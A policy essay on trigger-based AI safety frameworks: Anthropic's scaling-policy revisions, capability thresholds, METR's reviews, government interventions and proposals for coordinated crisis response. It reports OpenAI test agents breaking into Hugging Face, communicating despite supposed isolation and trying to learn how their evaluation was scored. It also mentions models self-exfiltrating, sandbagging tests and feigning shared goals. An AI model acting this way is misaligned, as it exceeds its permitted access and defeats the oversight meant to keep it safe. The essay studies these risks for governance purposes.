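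The hard part of these plans is testing whether a model has reached the trigger. Ideally, researchers would give determined amateurs basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to make a chemical or biological weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. A version with a harmless substitute for the weapon is possible but slow and expensive, so most developers have relied on much easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on those probably can't replace an expert adviser.

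This kind of test can show that a weak model lacks the dangerous capability, but once models answer all the easy questions, the developer can neither confirm the danger nor rule it out. Karnofsky also warns that testers may underestimate a model by prompting it badly, or overestimate it because it has memorised similar problems. He suggests leaving a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest the capability is near.

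Somebody also has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. In the companies' frameworks, that is the company.

### How the frameworks have changed

By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published trigger-based frameworks. OpenAI's framework had fixed rules for which risk levels barred a model from release or further development. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels but planned to choose safeguards case by case.

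OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, reducing its four risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical". It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk because it preferred to handle that through other policies. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment.

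Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework during 2025. In February it recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, which filled part of the gap in the 2024 version. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, since such models can be dangerous before any customer uses them.

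Anthropic has revised its framework seven times since the start of 2025. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives most of the reasons:

| Revision | Main changes | Effect | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
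| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk |
| February 2026 | Strictest safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry; adds risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure | If one developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |
| Early April 2026 | AI research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clearer | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
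| Late April 2026 | Trustees can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None |
| May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Hard to judge | To match the threat better |
| July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; fewer employees have to see full risk reports; the company must disclose redactions | Mixed | The threshold should catch runaway progress; some information is too sensitive to share widely |

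The most important revision to Anthropic's scaling policy came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In the new version, Anthropic said it "cannot commit" to following its strictest recommendations on its own. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen.

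Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In a close race with a careless rival, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. A pause would hurt the company most in that situation, which many people would also call the most dangerous.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes the rewrite's risk reports and public goals, though both rely largely on what the company says about itself. The Centre worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that nobody will keep. That seems right, but a government that relied on the old promise now has less to rely on.

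### Stronger safeguards without confirmation

The clearest success for these plans came in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company's tests hadn't shown that the model could seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but they couldn't rule it out either.

An October 2024 revision of the framework had made this decision the natural one. Before the revision, the framework relied on tests specified in advance. Afterward, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was still far from the threshold, so doubt alone could set off the trigger.

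Anthropic had also prepared in advance. In October 2024 it published a plan with four layers of protection: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of conversations, and a quick response to new ways of tricking the model. When the doubt arose seven months later, much of the design work was done. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's teams had needed to hire heavily to be ready in time, which suggests the commitment influenced the company well before the trigger fired.

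Once the trigger was met, Anthropic took the planned action when it released the model instead of after an attack. The measure also did fairly little harm if the model was in fact harmless, since some users lost answers about a narrow range of topics and Anthropic could exempt trusted researchers.

The safeguard was harder to carry out than to announce. Eight days before the release, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security standard had to stop. Its reason is plausible, since the threat it had in mind was many users getting around the filters, but changing a requirement just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

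A later disclosure is more worrying. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological filters. People outside the company had no way to know about the gap. A trigger-based plan therefore needs regular checks on the safeguard as well as on the capability.

### A trigger that fired on a forecast

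Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been much harder to apply. In February 2026 the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it had acted on doubt the year before.

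METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the company's wider argument that month. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

The threshold is now met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, the combined improvement was 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, it would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

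The July 2026 revision excluded doublings that only offset a slowdown in other sources of progress. For example, if the pace would have halved without AI research tools but stayed constant with them, the tools would have doubled the pace without meeting the threshold. Anthropic argues that in this case the trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. That definition is coherent, but a government might want to know much earlier that half of all AI progress depended on AI.

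In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

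Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of just 0.1, there would be about a 38% chance that the true figure was above 2. If a plan changes everything at exactly 2, people will therefore dispute whether that point has been reached when they most need to make a decision.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. The first, from October 26, warned that the company might not notice a big acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already occurred. In its November 9 documentation for its newest released model, the company said the model itself did not seem to have met the threshold,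 though this was uncertain.

Acting on a forecast is sensible if safeguards take time to build, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind that progress is finished. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't say which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR had access to far more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

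This is a dilemma because evidence of how AI speeds up research may also show how to do it. METR could at least state its overall conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The terms of METR's reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that whole review, though it made no redactions.

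Anthropic had promised ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, checked by AI for problems, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards. Some of this work began before the trigger fired. The security projects were under way by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its goal for testing its safeguards in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline.

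That is good preparation, but nothing in the list requires the company to slow down. The filing said only that Anthropic was evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as the latest.

The rules for outside review also have a loophole. Outside review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic based its decision on future models, so it isn't clear that any existing model counts.

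### When the test itself does the damage

If-then commitments assume that a developer can safely test for a dangerous capability. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's test of its agents' hacking skill led them to break into Hugging Face.

METR investigated the following month and found that agents OpenAI believed were isolated had been communicating with one another, and that hundreds had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Most thresholds describe what one model can do, so a developer could judge each agent safe and still be unprepared for what a large group does together.

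OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but nobody had agreed beforehand on how to respond to one. METR investigated quickly, but experts disagreed about whether to blame misaligned goals or a careless company. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

A lawsuit can uncover documents and give other companies a reason to be careful. But the complaint came four months after the attack, and by the faster estimate of AI progress, the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled in that time. Courts are a poor substitute for an agreed response, such as suspending similar tests until an outsider has checked their isolation.

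### Governments that acted before proof

A month before the break-in, the US government showed that it could act within days. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1.

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the result is licensing in practice. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request.

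The withdrawal shows that a government doesn't always need years to respond, since using an existing power can be much faster than passing a new law. The measure was also easy to reverse, as the models' return showed. But critics couldn't compare the withdrawal with any published threshold. In early November, the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

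This makes it very hard to judge whether the decision was a sensible precaution or a false alarm. Other developers also couldn't learn what to avoid. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 was also based on doubt, but the company said which capability it couldn't rule out and what it would do about it. A government that restricts other people's products has more reason to explain itself than a company that restricts its own.

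The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, instead sets calendar deadlines. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

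Because these commitments depend on dates rather than capability thresholds, nobody has to detect that a threshold has been crossed, and a company can't avoid a December 31 deadline by training its model to do badly on a test. But the dates stay the same even if progress speeds up. The auditors will also start before they have minimum standards to audit against, and the commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline doesn't break the law.

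### Preparing to respond together

The confusion after the July attack fits the argument in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) that developers' frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and include little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's computers but be unable to improve itself any further. The company's trigger may require it to hold back such a model without specifying which cloud provider to call or who has the authority to shut the copies down.

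Experiments with climate games suggest why people don't solve this problem on their own. When players didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, they contributed too little to avoid it, even though they all wanted to. Each player expected the others to contribute too little, so contributing seemed pointless.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, through which organizations would share their plans with one another before a crisis. A public authority would write a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan. Each plan would state what would make the organization act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and for plans that clash.

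A company with a good plan could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Mengesha recognises that companies might file impressive plans they couldn't carry out, and that everyone might mistake a full registry for real preparedness. The bond also gives a company a reason to choose a trigger that will hardly ever be met, so the authority would need the power to reject weak triggers.

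A registry also can't help if a government lacks the means to carry out its plan. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify those means. Britain's experience shows why planning for the most likely crisis isn't enough. An influenza pandemic topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

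They built a library of scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and chose them for variety instead of likelihood. For each scenario, they asked whether a given government capability would be useful, whether officials could use it in time without preparing, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how much the capability would help and what harm it might do.

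In the pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing AI systems already in use. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the pilot's 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all 12 ready only about 28% of the time.

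These findings are tentative. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, and nobody rated any capability more than twice. The method also has no triggers for when a government should start investing, so those have to come from elsewhere. But naming an agency to lead in each kind of crisis takes few resources, and a government can do it without settling how likely the crisis is.

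RAND's "Day After AGI" crisis exercises, a series of 52 two-hour discussions, test how people might behave in such an emergency. In the "Two Moonshots" scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have built it already and asks the US government for immediate support. Girven reports that across six runs, the players wanted reliable ways to verify technical claims, quick analysis of threats from AI, and established ways of working with the leading companies.

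In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold and withheld much of the evidence. Investors and legislators reading the filing were in much the same position as the officials in the exercise, who had to respond to a company's claim about its own technology with no independent way to check it.

Another scenario involves the accidental release of a virus that AI helped to design. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, whose top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Their recommendations depended on how they answered a few questions, such as whether AI transforms the biological threat or merely adds to it, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous people. Players in a two-hour game may behave differently in a real crisis,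 but the exercises can show which disagreements a government should try to settle beforehand.

### Can companies hold themselves to a trigger?

The most obvious objection to developers' commitments is that companies choose their own triggers and can rewrite them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trustees must also approve it if the company's case depends heavily on how much risk other developers are creating anyway. The board can change the policy after consulting the trustees, and doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

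Critics have some reason to question the timing of the February 2026 rewrite, which came two weeks after Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the AI research threshold. The timing doesn't show that the company was trying to escape its promise, and its argument about careless rivals deserves an answer on its merits.

Some triggers also need rewriting. Anthropic's early policy would have required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. The company later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify them. If that was correct, a rigid rule would have required unnecessary safeguards. But a company that is free to correct its triggers could also remove one because it is inconvenient. Requiring several months' notice and an outside review before any loosening would make this harder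 while still allowing corrections.

Competition is a more serious problem, because it affects honest companies too. Suppose a pause would lose a company 10 units of value and spare the world an expected loss of 100, of which the company would bear 5. The pause is worthwhile overall, but it leaves the company 5 units worse off. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that without outside verification and enforcement, companies tend to give in to commercial pressure. Promises to match careful rivals help a little, but only if companies can tell how careful their rivals are.

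Published thresholds also differ so much between developers that outsiders can't easily compare them. In October 2026 Google reported no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, and in November Anthropic said it expected its progress to double in speed. The two companies may be in different situations or just measuring different things. A law that set a common threshold and required everyone to act at once would deal with both problems. Karnofsky always meant the voluntary commitments to be a trial run for something like that.

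A warning can also arrive on time and change nothing because people explain it away. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, suggests that people writing triggers in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have now done these things or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause, as they would once have committed to do.

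The post is right that people get used to things that would have alarmed them a few years ago. But its triggers were chosen in hindsight, and "deceptive behaviour" could mean anything from a false excuse on a coding task to a plan to disable oversight. Someone in 2020 might reasonably have wanted a pause for the second but not the first. Sceptics who had agreed to a vague trigger could also easily have said that the behaviour observed wasn't what they had meant.

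People could respond better to the next incident like the July 2026 break-in if they agreed on a response now. The agreement could apply whenever an agent gains access to another organisation's computers without permission, whatever its motive. It might require the developer to suspend that kind of test and give an outside investigator full access within a week. People who blame misaligned goals and people who blame careless companies could both accept these terms.
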